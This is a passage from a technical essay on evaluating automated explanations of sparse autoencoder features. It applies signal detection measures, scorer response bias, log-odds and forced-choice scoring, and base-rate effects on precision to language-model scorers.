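The narrow explanation from the previous section has H = 0.25 and F = 0, and the broad one has H = 0.75 and F = 0.2. Balanced accuracy favours the broad one, at 0.775 against 0.625. The narrow one's d′ is infinite, because z(0) is minus infinity. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common remedy, which adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of texts of each kind, before calculating the rates. With 100 texts of each kind, the corrected d′ is 1.91 for the narrow explanation and 1.50 for the broad one, which reverses the balanced accuracy ranking. With the same observed rates but SAEBench's 4 activating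 texts and 10 negatives, the corrected d′ is 1.17 for the narrow explanation and 1.27 for the broad one, so the broad one ranks higher again.

The normal model can fit very badly, as the "don't stop" neuron shows. Suppose the explanation is "the word stop after don't", which covers 60 per cent of the activating texts, and the word "stop" appears in none of the negatives. Suppose also that the scorer recognises every match but can't distinguish the other activating texts from the negatives, so it accepts the same share, g, of both. Then the hit rate is H = 0.6 + 0.4g and the false-alarm rate is F = g, so the ROC curve is a straight line from (0, 0.6) to (1, 1).

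| Share of unmatched texts accepted (g) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.604 | 0.01 | 0.797 | 2.59 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.20 | 0.740 | 1.31 | 0.80 |

Here d′ falls by half because the scorer guesses yes more often, while balanced accuracy is more stable. Landy describes models of this kind, called threshold models, in which the observer either detects the signal or doesn't, and has no finer evidence. They are a rival to the standard theory in psychology. In a detection test, they may describe an explanation well if it names one definite pattern and misses another.

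### False discoveries

The wrong measure can make a difference in response bias look like a difference in sensitivity. In *Type I error rates and power analyses for single-point sensitivity measures* (2008), Rotello and colleagues simulated experiments in which two conditions had the same sensitivity but different response biases, and counted how often a statistical test reported a difference in sensitivity. A sound measure should produce this false result about 5 per cent of the time. All the common measures often exceeded that rate, and the errors were fewest when a measure's assumptions matched the way the simulation generated the data.

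Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, repeated the work with 1,476 combinations of settings and 10,000 simulated experiments for each. The two conditions in each experiment used the same evidence and differed only in their thresholds. They tested H − F, d′, d_a and an older measure called A′. H − F rises and falls with balanced accuracy, so a false result for one is also a false result for the other.

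The false-positive rate stayed at 5 per cent for d′ when the distributions were normal and equally wide, and for H − F when they were rectangular. For other combinations of measure and distribution, the error rates of H − F, A′ and d′ were too high and rose with the size of the experiment. With distributions of unequal width, 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, d′ gave a false positive in 98 to 100 per cent of the experiments.

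More data makes the problem worse because it reduces random error without removing the effect of the threshold. This is a concern in automated interpretability, where comparing two explainer models may involve thousands of features. If one explainer's wording makes the scorer stricter, balanced accuracy could show a highly significant difference between explainers whose explanations are equally informative, and another team would probably replicate it. The false difference may be small even when the error rate is high, because in a big enough sample even a tiny effect of the threshold will be statistically significant. The size of a difference therefore matters more than its significance.

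Simulations depend on their assumptions, so Levi and colleagues also tested people. They had 960 participants study two lists of words and, after each list, rate 126 words on a six-point scale from surely new to surely old. Half of the words were old in both tests, but the instructions suggested that only 30 per cent were old in one test and 70 per cent in the other. Participants called 40.6 per cent of the words old in the first test and 60 per cent in the second, while the ROC curves for the two tests overlapped, which indicates that memory was equally good in both. The average slope of the z-scored curve was 0.799, so the evidence for old words varied about 25 per cent more than the evidence for new ones. When they repeatedly divided the participants into many small experiments and compared the two tests in each, only d_a kept the rate of false results near 5 per cent.

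This is strong evidence about human memory for words, but it doesn't establish that a slope of 0.8, or even a normal distribution, describes a language model that matches texts to explanations.

### Can a measure avoid assumptions?

Many researchers have turned to A′ because it seemed to require no assumptions about the evidence. Pollack and Norman proposed it in 1964 as an estimate of the area under the ROC curve from a single point. Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, trace its history and put quotation marks around "nonparametric", the usual description of it. When H is at least as large as F, the formula is

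A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

A′ contains no z-scores, so it works even when F is 0. But Levi and colleagues explain that it implicitly assumes either rectangular or logistic distributions, depending on the sensitivity. In the earlier example with a d′ of 2, A′ is 0.91 when the scorer is neutral and 0.86 when c is 1, while the true area is 0.921 in both cases. A′ therefore still depends on the threshold, though it varies less than balanced accuracy does. However, Stanislaw and Todorov cite a 1993 paper by Donaldson, which suggests that A′ may estimate sensitivity better than d′ when the distributions are normal but differ in width.

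An alternative is to measure the whole ROC curve, which requires more than yes-or-no answers. Psychologists usually ask for confidence ratings. With a six-point scale, an analyst first counts only a 6 as yes, then a 5 or a 6, and so on, which gives five points on the curve from one set of answers. In *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022) criticise memory research for relying on yes-or-no tasks, because performance measures for these tasks depend on distributions of memory signals that nobody can determine from the answers.

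Ratings have limits. In simulations by Levi and colleagues, d_a failed when the distributions were rectangular. Its error rate also rose to about 10 per cent with 100 participants and only 64 trials per condition, because the slope estimates were less accurate. In their experiment with people, they had to exclude 269 participants who had used too few of the ratings. A detection test with 14 texts could not provide a useful slope estimate for each explanation.

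Calculating the AUC doesn't require a slope, but it does require enough points. The simplest method joins the observed points with straight lines, which usually underestimates the area because the true curve bulges above them. Yes-or-no answers give only one point to join to the corners, so the area equals balanced accuracy and still depends on the threshold. Even with several points, the estimated area can depend on where they lie along the curve, and Levi and colleagues report that response bias can affect it. However, *Signal detection theory, the approach of choice*, which compared methods for analysing confidence ratings, found that measures based on area were the most consistent. The two findings may be compatible, since the error from joining points with straight lines shrinks as the number of distinct ratings grows. People can use only a limited number of ratings reliably, whereas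 a language model computes a probability for each possible answer before it gives one.

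## How can the scorer's threshold be taken out of the score?

Rewording a question can change how readily a language model says yes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human habit of agreeing with whatever a survey asks. Five models answered questions from nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question had five versions. The neutral version offered two options, such as "Valid" or "Void". The other four were yes-or-no questions that asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was (once with "do you" and once with "don't you"), and whether the model disagreed.

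In English, the models tended to answer "no". GPT-4o rejected the first option in 37 per cent of the neutral questions but 63 per cent of the plain yes-or-no questions, and the other four models also rejected it more often in the plain yes-or-no version. When the question was whether the model disagreed, "no" meant agreement. Four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they had rejected the first option in the neutral version, so they seemed to favour the word rather than the opinion it expressed. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

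These results look like a change of threshold. In all five models, the plain yes-or-no version lowered both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate in English. Sensitivity may have changed as well.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some models strongly favour yes and others no. It also summarises earlier work which found that, when a prompt contains worked examples, models favour the most common answer among the examples, the most recent answer, and common words. Detection and fuzzing prompts contain such examples. In the American football example from the first section, two of the five answers are yes in the detection version and three are yes in the fuzzing version. The scorer could therefore use different thresholds in the two tests for reasons unrelated to the explanations.

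A yes also combines the model's verdict with its preference for a word and its preference for whichever option comes first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the three. In 1.35 million trials with ten models and twenty moral dilemmas, bias was widespread but of a different kind in each model, and the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the question.

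In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared how seven language models and eight typed decision models chose the better of two answers. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight were biased by the order of the answers, despite an instruction to ignore it. Swapping the answers changed up to 24 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the question did. For the five language models from 2026, the figure was at most 6.

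These studies concern judging in general, not explanations of features. The closest evidence on features comes from van der Ben and colleagues, who reworded each explanation three times. Stable differences between features accounted for 82 and 93 per cent of the variance in detection scores on the two language models they studied, but only 24 and 27 per cent in fuzzing scores. Rewording therefore had little effect on detection scores and a large effect on fuzzing scores, although it is unclear whether it changed the scorer's threshold or its sensitivity. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the new wordings, so the scores may look more stable than they would with another scorer.

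Researchers set the threshold deliberately in some prompts. For another test, called purity, van der Ben and colleagues tell the scorer to "use conservative ratings" and to choose the lower rating when in doubt. Batching may also shift the threshold, because a scorer given five texts at once can compare them and might accept the best of a poor batch. A tester could check this by scoring the same texts individually and in batches, then comparing the yes rates.

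### An AUC that still has a threshold

An AUC calculated from yes-or-no answers equals balanced accuracy, as the previous section mentioned, so it still depends on the threshold. Counting pairs of texts shows why the two are equal. The scorer wins a pair only by accepting the activating text and rejecting the other, which happens in a share H(1 − F) of pairs. It ties, which counts as half a win, when it accepts both or rejects both. So

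AUC = H(1 − F) + ½[HF + (1 − H)(1 − F)] = (H + 1 − F)/2

This equals balanced accuracy. With H = 0.80 and F = 0.10, the scorer wins 72 per cent of the pairs and ties 26 per cent. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUC of 0.85, the same as the balanced accuracy in the first section.

Van der Ben and colleagues describe their detection score as the AUC of a binary classifier. Their scorer returns only a one or a zero for each of ten strongly activating texts and ten random ones, so this AUC equals balanced accuracy, which is also plain accuracy because the two groups are the same size. Their fuzzing AUC also comes from ones and zeros. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* instead calculates its detection AUC from graded answers. Readers have to check what the scorer returned for each text to know which kind of AUC a paper reports.

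### Graded answers

A scorer can give more than a yes or a no in several ways. The table compares them for a test with 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts.

| Method | Requests | What the scorer must return |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, five texts at a time | 20 | A list of answers |
| Log odds, one text at a time | 100 | Token probabilities |
| Rating, one text at a time | 100 | A number |
| Ten yes-or-no answers per text | 1,000 | Answers that vary |
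| Forced choice, 50 pairs in both orders | 100 | A choice, preferably with its probability |

The log odds come directly from the model's probabilities. The tester shows the scorer the explanation and one text, asks whether the text activates the feature, and reads the probability of each possible first token of the answer. Since a model can write the same answer as "Yes" or "yes", the tester adds up the forms of each answer and calculates

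evidence = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

Ranking the texts by this number gives a full ROC curve. If a scorer's preference for yes adds the same amount to every text's number, the order of the texts and the AUC do not change.

Models are often nearly certain. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments that measures answers this way, 59 per cent of the examples had a probability of "Acceptable" below 0.1. Tiny differences in probability are still visible in the log odds. The AUC depends only on the order of the texts, so it doesn't need the logarithm, but it does need unrounded probabilities. Lukassen and colleagues report that Jev, one of the typed decision models, rounds its probabilities to two decimals. Two texts with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004 would tie.

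*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that even scores that don't depend on a threshold can depend heavily on which models write and score the explanations. It tested the 100 features of a GPT-2 SAE whose removal harmed the language model most. With random negatives, the mean AUC was 0.47 when a Qwen model wrote the explanations and a Mistral model scored them, but 0.67 when the two swapped roles. The same swap reduced the measured advantage of a modified SAE over the standard one from 0.26 to 0.05. A constant preference for yes or no can't explain these differences. Mistral may have written better explanations, or Qwen may have made better use of them. The swap changed both roles, so these results can't separate the two effects.

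The choice of answer words can also affect the score. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) has models answer A or B, where one letter stands for true and the other for false. Swapping the letters had a large effect on the probability of the same answer, so the study assigns them at random to average out the preference. This suits the study's aim of checking whether probabilities are accurate on average, but it would lower an AUC. Suppose a scorer with a d′ of 2 adds one standard deviation of evidence to whichever meaning A has. If A always means yes, every text gains the same amount and the AUC is 0.921. If the meaning of A varies at random from text to text, some texts gain a standard deviation and others lose one, and the AUC falls to 0.835. A tester should therefore keep one assignment for all texts, or use both for every text and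 average the log odds, which takes twice as many queries.

The main obstacles are that some providers do not reveal token probabilities and that the input gets longer. Paulo and colleagues, who suggest using token probabilities to improve detection and fuzzing, estimate that detection on 100 texts takes 17,000 input tokens in batches of five. About 12,000 of these are instructions and worked examples repeated in every request. Sending one text per request would raise the total to roughly 65,000, although providers often charge less for repeated text. Typed decision models are a cheaper source of probabilities. In a comparison by Lukassen and colleagues, the median language-model judge from 2026 cost 37 times as much as the median typed model, mostly because the language models also wrote an explanation of each verdict. Chen has used Jev in simulation tests of feature explanations, where it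 did far better with the right explanation than with one from another feature.

Log odds do not remove a preference that varies from text to text. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed model fell from 99 to 42 per cent. In about a fifth of cases, some irrelevant cues also moved the model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict. A scorer of features could similarly rate texts with a certain tone or length higher, which would change the order of the texts.

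A rating scale works even with models whose probabilities aren't available. The scorer rates how well each text fits the explanation, say from 0 to 10, and the tester uses each rating in turn as the threshold. If the scorer uses only a few of the numbers, many texts will tie and the scale will be less precise. When probabilities are available, the tester can break most of the ties by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, as in simulation.

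An experiment with invented features suggests how much information yes-or-no answers can lose. For each of 80 features, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared a correct explanation with one that named the same two activating scenes but reversed which one activated the feature more. Scoring by ordering the scenes identified the correct explanation 12 percentage points more often than scoring by rating their strength, and 42 points more often than binary detection. Even a perfect yes-or-no scorer couldn't have told the explanations apart, since both named the same activating scenes. The experiment shows that graded answers help when explanations differ about strength, but it doesn't show that they help as much when explanations differ about which texts activate the feature.

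Repeated sampling takes more computation than any other way of getting a graded answer. The tester asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and uses the share of yes answers as the evidence. Most repetitions add little when the probability of yes is close to 0 or 1. If that probability is 0.001 for one text and 0.05 for another, ten samples of each will produce no yes for either text about 59 per cent of the time. In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, the 2026 language models repeated between 91 and 98 per cent of their verdicts on a set of user questions. Sampling makes sense mainly when a model's probabilities are unavailable and it uses a rating scale badly.

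### Forced choice

Forced choice between an activating and a non-activating text also avoids the threshold. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), human annotators read an explanation and chose between a text that strongly activated the feature and a similar text that did not activate it, shown in random order.

A preference for one position lowers accuracy, from 0.921 to 0.872 in the previous section's example. Asking about every pair in both orders and averaging the two accuracies still gives 0.872. To cancel the preference, the tester has to average each text's probabilities across the two orders before choosing, which restores accuracy to 0.921. When Lukassen and colleagues did this with typed models, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

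Forced choice is useful for ranking explanations but gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate. Two explanations can win the same share of pairs even though one is too broad and the other too narrow. The choice of negatives still matters as much, because with random negatives the explanation "the word stop" would win almost every pair.

Intruder detection extends forced choice to five texts and doesn't use an explanation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, show a scorer four texts that activate a feature to a similar degree and one, the intruder, that doesn't activate it, and ask which is the odd one out. They mark the active tokens in the four texts and random tokens in the intruder. Random guessing would find the intruder 20 per cent of the time. When they did the task themselves on 56 features, they found it 65 per cent of the time on average,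 and 78 per cent of the time when the four texts were among those that activated the feature most strongly.

In intruder detection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human scores. This is higher than the 0.69 between fuzzing and human ratings in an earlier study, but the two figures are not directly comparable. People did the same task as the model in intruder detection, whereas in the earlier study they rated how well an explanation described a text. Intruder detection can't be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, but it can help to interpret a low detection score. If a scorer finds the intruder easily but does badly with the explanation, the explanation is probably at fault, since the feature has a pattern that the scorer can recognise.

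### Threshold-free scores already in use

Paulo and colleagues calculate two scores from graded evidence, and neither asks the scorer a question. The surprisal score measures whether an explanation makes a text easier to predict. A language model calculates the probability of the text after reading the explanation, and again after reading the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences". The evidence is the difference

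log P(text | explanation) − log P(text | uninformative description)

A good explanation should raise the probability of activating texts more than that of other texts, and one score uses this increase as its evidence. The embedding score uses the similarity between the explanation and each text, measured by a model with 400 million parameters. Both scores are the AUC for telling activating texts from other texts using this evidence. Embedding costs about $50 per 100,000 features, compared with $588 for detection with Llama 70B.

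Neither the surprisal score nor the embedding score matches human ratings well. Over 81 explanations, the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding, compared with 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. The main reason may be that the two methods make poor use of the explanation. A language model that reads "the word plus, used to add an item to a list" can check a text for exactly that, while an embedding model mostly compares subject matter. Another possible reason is that raters could give the top rating only to an explanation that described which tokens were active, while the embedding score compares whole texts. This is less likely, because detection also judges whole texts and did much better.

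The scores differ in much more than the threshold, so the comparison does not show that thresholds are harmless. A fairer test would use one scorer and the same texts, and compare how well detection scores based on its yes-or-no answers and on its log odds agree with people. Log odds seem the best choice when a capable model's probabilities are available, because they keep the detection task and remove any constant preference for yes. When the probabilities are not available, ratings or forced choice in both orders are reasonable substitutes.

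### Correcting yes-or-no counts

Many published results contain only yes-or-no answers. If the hit rate and false-alarm rate are available, anyone can calculate d′ without new requests to the scorer, but d′ removes the threshold only under the equal-variance assumption discussed in the previous section. When a scorer makes no mistakes, d′ also depends on the size of the test. With the usual correction for rates of 0 and 1, it is 3.38 on ten texts of each kind and 5.16 on 100 of each. Tests of different sizes are therefore hard to compare, especially when scores are high.

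A correction from medicine starts from the yes rate instead. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen showed how to estimate the share of people with a disease from an imperfect test. If a share π of cases is truly positive, the test says yes in a share

yes rate = πH + (1 − π)F

of all cases. Solving for π gives

π = (yes rate − F) / (H − F)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this to language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. They estimate H and F from a smaller calibration set that people have also marked.

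Suppose half of a set of answers are correct. A lenient judge with H = 0.9 and F = 0.3 accepts 60 per cent of them, and a strict judge with H = 0.7 and F = 0.1 accepts 40 per cent. The formula removes the effect of the threshold, giving (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.5 for the lenient judge and (0.4 − 0.1)/0.6 = 0.5 for the strict one.

The correction requires human labels. By the variance formula of Lee and colleagues, the lenient judge would need about 640 labelled answers, half of them correct, for a 95 per cent confidence interval 10 percentage points wide, even if it marked an unlimited number of other answers, because the uncertainty comes from estimating H and F. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when H − F is small, since the formula divides by it. If a judge never outputs yes, its yes rate cannot put any limit on the true rate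 without human data, according to *Catching One in Five* (2026).

The correction also assumes that H and F are the same in the calibration set as in the cases being corrected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The model had a hit rate of 61/70 and a false-alarm rate of 3/94 on the calibration set, and the study used these rates to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The calibration set contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so the study calls the assumption that the rates apply to such pairs "plausible but untested".

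The formula estimates the wrong quantity for scoring an explanation. It estimates how many texts activate the feature, which a tester can find out exactly by running the network. Because the formula corrects for all of the scorer's errors, it should give the same estimate for a good explanation and a poor one. The correction is more useful for claims that depend on human judgment, such as the share of an SAE's explanations that people would accept as accurate.

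A tester who knows the firing rate can use the formula in reverse to check H and F. Suppose a detection test gives H = 0.80 and F = 0.10 for a feature that fires on one text in 1,000. The scorer should then answer yes on about 10 per cent of ordinary texts. If it answers yes on only 2 per cent, the formula gives a firing rate of −11 per cent, which is impossible, so the error rates from the test do not apply to ordinary text. The test may have used unusually difficult negatives, or its high share of activating texts may have made the scorer more lenient. With a feature this rare, almost every yes on ordinary text is a false alarm, so the yes rate there is a good estimate of F.

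## How does a feature's firing rate change what a score means?

In 1978, Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of the people who do not have it. How likely is a person with a positive result to have the disease? Almost half answered 95 per cent. Only 11 gave the correct answer, which is 2 per cent if the test catches every case. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, use the study to show how readily even highly educated people ignore a base rate, which is how common something is before anyone runs a test.

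A feature's base rate is its firing rate, which is easy to overlook when interpreting explanation scores. The hit rate, the false-alarm rate, d′ and the AUC describe how a scorer treats activating and non-activating texts, but not how common each is in ordinary text. Removing the effect of the scorer's threshold from a score does not add that information.

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, had already raised the problem in clinical psychology, where clinicians often use fallible tests to predict rare outcomes such as suicide. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse the probability that a patient with a certain diagnosis shows a sign with the probability that a patient who shows the sign has the diagnosis. In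 a detection test, the first is the hit rate and the second is precision. Meehl and Rosen also complained that base rates were "virtually never reported", which made it hard to tell whether a test predicted better than the base rate alone.

As the first section showed, precision depends on the firing rate π. It is the share of ordinary texts that are hits, divided by the share that get a yes:

precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

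Doctors call this quantity the positive predictive value.

### A score of 0.975 and a precision of 2 per cent

Suppose that a feature fires on bankruptcy filings, which make up 0.1 per cent of texts, and that its explanation is "legal and financial writing". The explanation is true of 5 per cent of texts, including every text that activates the feature, and the scorer applies it perfectly. (All these numbers are invented.) Counts are easier to follow than percentages here, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found in 1995 for medical problems of this kind, according to *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*

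| In 100,000 ordinary texts | Explanation true | Explanation false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Feature not active | 4,900 | 95,000 | 99,900 |

The hit rate is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 4,900/99,900, or 0.049, so balanced accuracy is 0.975. But only 100 of the 5,000 texts that fit the explanation activate the feature, so precision is 2 per cent.

Meehl and Rosen wanted a test to produce more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. This explanation falls well short of that standard, since it is correct on 95.1 per cent of ordinary texts and a scorer that always said no would be correct on 99.9 per cent. The standard is too strict for some purposes. A researcher collecting bankruptcy filings would much rather search the 5,000 texts the explanation flags than all 100,000, and the scorer that always said no would find no filings. The explanation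 is therefore useful for filtering texts, even though it is a poor description of what the feature responds to.

### Likelihood ratios

The same calculation is simpler in odds. The likelihood ratio of a yes answer is H/F, the number of times more often the scorer says yes to an activating text than to a non-activating one. Multiplying the odds before the answer by this ratio gives the odds after it:

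odds after a yes = π/(1 − π) × H/F

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the rule with a hit-and-run accident. In a city where 15 per cent of cabs are Blue and the rest Green, a witness who identifies either colour correctly 80 per cent of the time says the cab was Blue. The odds of a Blue cab start at 15 to 85. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the odds become 12 to 17. The probability that the cab was Blue is therefore 41 per cent, though most people answer 80 per cent.

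For the bankruptcy feature, the odds start at 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.049, or about 20, so the odds after a yes are 1 to 49. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* discusses a real test with about the same ratio, which screens for chromosomal abnormalities in pregnancy. Among 20-year-old mothers, where one fetus in 1,000 is affected, 2 per cent of positive results are correct. Among 42-year-olds, where the rate is one in 38, 34 per cent of positive results from the same test are correct.

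The next table gives the precision for several likelihood ratios and firing rates.

| Firing rate (share of texts) | Likelihood ratio 20 | Likelihood ratio 100 | Likelihood ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

A scorer's "yes" is more likely to be right than wrong only if the likelihood ratio (the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate) exceeds (1 − π)/π, where π is the fraction of texts on which the feature fires. For a feature that fires on one text in 1,000, that threshold is 999. Even with a perfect hit rate, the scorer could then say yes to no more than about one in 1,000 non-activating texts.

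Balanced accuracy barely reflects such differences because it depends on H − F, not H/F. A narrower explanation of the bankruptcy feature with H = 0.952 and F = 0.001 would also have a balanced accuracy of 0.975, but its likelihood ratio would be 952 and its precision 49 per cent. It would miss about one activating text in 20 but produce 98 per cent fewer false alarms than the broader explanation.

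### What 100 random negatives cannot rule out

A test with 100 random negatives would produce about five false alarms for "legal and financial writing". The tester would see them, but 95 correct rejections out of 100 look like a good result. Smaller false-alarm rates are harder to detect. Suppose two explanations both catch every activating text of a feature with a firing rate of 0.1 per cent. One has F = 0.01 and a precision of 9 per cent, and the other has F = 0.001 and a precision of 50 per cent. On 100 negatives, the first produces one false alarm on average and the second 0.1, so both will often produce none.

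How high could F be when a test finds no false alarms? If the true rate is F, the chance that n random negatives produce none is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the usual 95 per cent upper limit:

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 100 negatives, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 3.0 per cent. If a feature fires on 0.1 per cent of texts, an explanation with a perfect test score and no false alarms could still have a precision as low as 3.3 per cent. The table assumes a hit rate of 1, so a real explanation's precision could be even lower.

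| Random negatives, all rejected | Upper limit on F | Lowest precision, firing rate 1% | Lowest precision, firing rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (SAEBench) | 26% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 20 (EleutherAI) | 14% | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| 100 (Paulo and colleagues) | 3.0% | 25% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 77% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 97% | 77% |

To show that an explanation could reach 50 per cent precision for the rarer feature, a tester would need about 3,000 random negatives with no false alarms, 30 times as many negatives as Paulo and colleagues use. These figures are limits, not estimates. Many explanations with no false alarms in 100 negatives probably have a false-alarm rate far below 3 per cent, but the test cannot identify them.

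### When the "random" texts activate the feature

Frequent features cause a different problem, because a scorer can do well on them without telling any texts apart. Suppose the scorer says yes to every text in a random sample. Its hit rate is 1 and its precision equals the firing rate. Many researchers combine precision and the hit rate into F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × H / (precision + H)

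A scorer that labels every text as activating gets an F1 score of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of texts that activate the feature. The area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the hit rate as the threshold moves, also has a baseline that depends on π. If the scorer ranks texts at random, a share π of the texts above any threshold will activate the feature on average, so the expected area is about π.

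| Firing rate (share of texts) | F1 for "always yes" | Expected precision-recall area for random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 |

An F1 of 0.5 is remarkable for a feature that fires on one text in 1,000 and almost worthless for one that fires on three in ten. If a test uses a fixed mix of activating and non-activating texts, the share of activating texts matters instead of the firing rate. With equal numbers of each, always saying yes gives an F1 of 0.67 for every feature, however rarely it fires. Always saying yes gives a balanced accuracy and an AUC of 0.5 in all these cases, and the next section weighs that advantage against the fact that neither metric measures precision.

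SAEBench's floor of 0.714 is the score for always answering no when none of the ten random texts activates the feature. If two do, that strategy is right on only eight of the 14 texts and scores 0.571. If three do, always answering no and always answering yes both score 0.5, and if all ten do, always answering yes gets a perfect score. Labelling all random texts as negatives would be worse, because a perfect explanation would then be marked wrong on each random text that activates the feature. With two such texts, it would score 0.857.

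A feature can seem rare and still fire in many random texts, because researchers often report firing rates per token. If a feature is active on a share t of tokens, and its firings are independent, the share of texts with L tokens that activate it is

π = 1 − (1 − t)ᴸ

At t = 0.1 per cent, π is 3 per cent for texts of 32 tokens, 12 per cent for SAEBench's texts of 128 tokens, and 23 per cent for texts of 256 tokens. These figures assume that the feature fires independently on each token, which probably makes them too high. A feature that fires once on a legal contract will probably fire on it again, so its activity is concentrated in fewer texts. If the feature fired four times on average in each 256-token text that activated it, π would be only 6.4 per cent for texts of that length.

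Confusing a feature's firing rate per token with its rate per text can greatly change the estimated precision. Suppose the likelihood ratio is 20 and the feature fires on 0.1 per cent of tokens. Using the token rate gives a precision of 2 per cent, but the feature fires in 3.2 per cent of 32-token texts, and using that rate gives the correct precision of 39 per cent. A tester should measure the firing rate π on texts of the same length as those in the test.

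### Firing rates and published scores

Few studies report scores by firing rate. The most direct evidence comes from *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines features of a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. An early comparison of two groups of features with matching firing rates found no difference between them, because the matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band "where almost no [feature] is crisply interpretable". The study then sampled 150 features from three bands between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing rate and tested them by intruder detection, using stretches of protein instead of texts. Random guessing is right 20 per cent of the time regardless of firing rate, so chance accuracy would not distort a comparison between bands. However, the study covers only one SAE and an unusual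 kind of data.

Some very frequent features do have a clear role. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorts such features in the model Gemma 2 2B with automated tests, which it describes as imperfect. Some of them track a token's position relative to the start of a sentence or paragraph. A whole-text test works poorly for such a feature if it is active somewhere in nearly every text, because there are hardly any negatives to compare. Its explanation would have to predict which tokens activate it. A low detection score for a frequent feature may therefore be due as much to the test as to the feature.

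Comparisons between SAEs offer indirect evidence, because an SAE's design fixes the average firing rate of its features. If an SAE has M features and L0 of them are active on a typical token, the average feature is active on L0/M of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues report that automated interpretability scores generally rise as SAEs get larger, and that a lower L0 often helps. Both changes lower the average firing rate.

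Part of such a rise could come from the test mixture. Suppose the explanations in three SAEs are equally good, all with H = 0.6 and F = 0.05, and each SAE has 80 features active per token. The table shows the results of applying the independence formula to SAEBench's texts, assuming that each random text gets its true label.

| SAE size | Average firing rate per token | Share of 128-token texts | Expected accuracy |
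|---|---|---|---|
| 4k features | 2.0% | 92% | 0.62 |
| 16k features | 0.49% | 47% | 0.73 |
| 65k features | 0.12% | 14% | 0.81 |

Accuracy rises by 0.19 although the scorer is no better at recognising either kind of text. In the small SAE, most random texts are activating, so the score depends mainly on the hit rate, which is low. In the large SAE, most are not, so the score depends mainly on correct rejections, which are easy. The true effect, which nobody seems to have measured, is probably much smaller, because firings cluster and a few very frequent features pull the average up.

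The proportion of activating texts can't be the whole explanation, because Paulo and colleagues always use 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts and also find higher scores for larger SAEs. On Gemma 2 9B, the median detection score was 0.70 for SAEs with 16k features and 0.74 for those with 131k. For neurons, they compared counting only the 256 most active on each token with counting only the top 32. The stricter rule makes each neuron fire less often, and it raised the median detection score from 0.57 to 0.59. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the median was 0.53 under both rules. Rarer features may be easier to describe, or random non-activating texts may be easier to reject when the feature is narrow.

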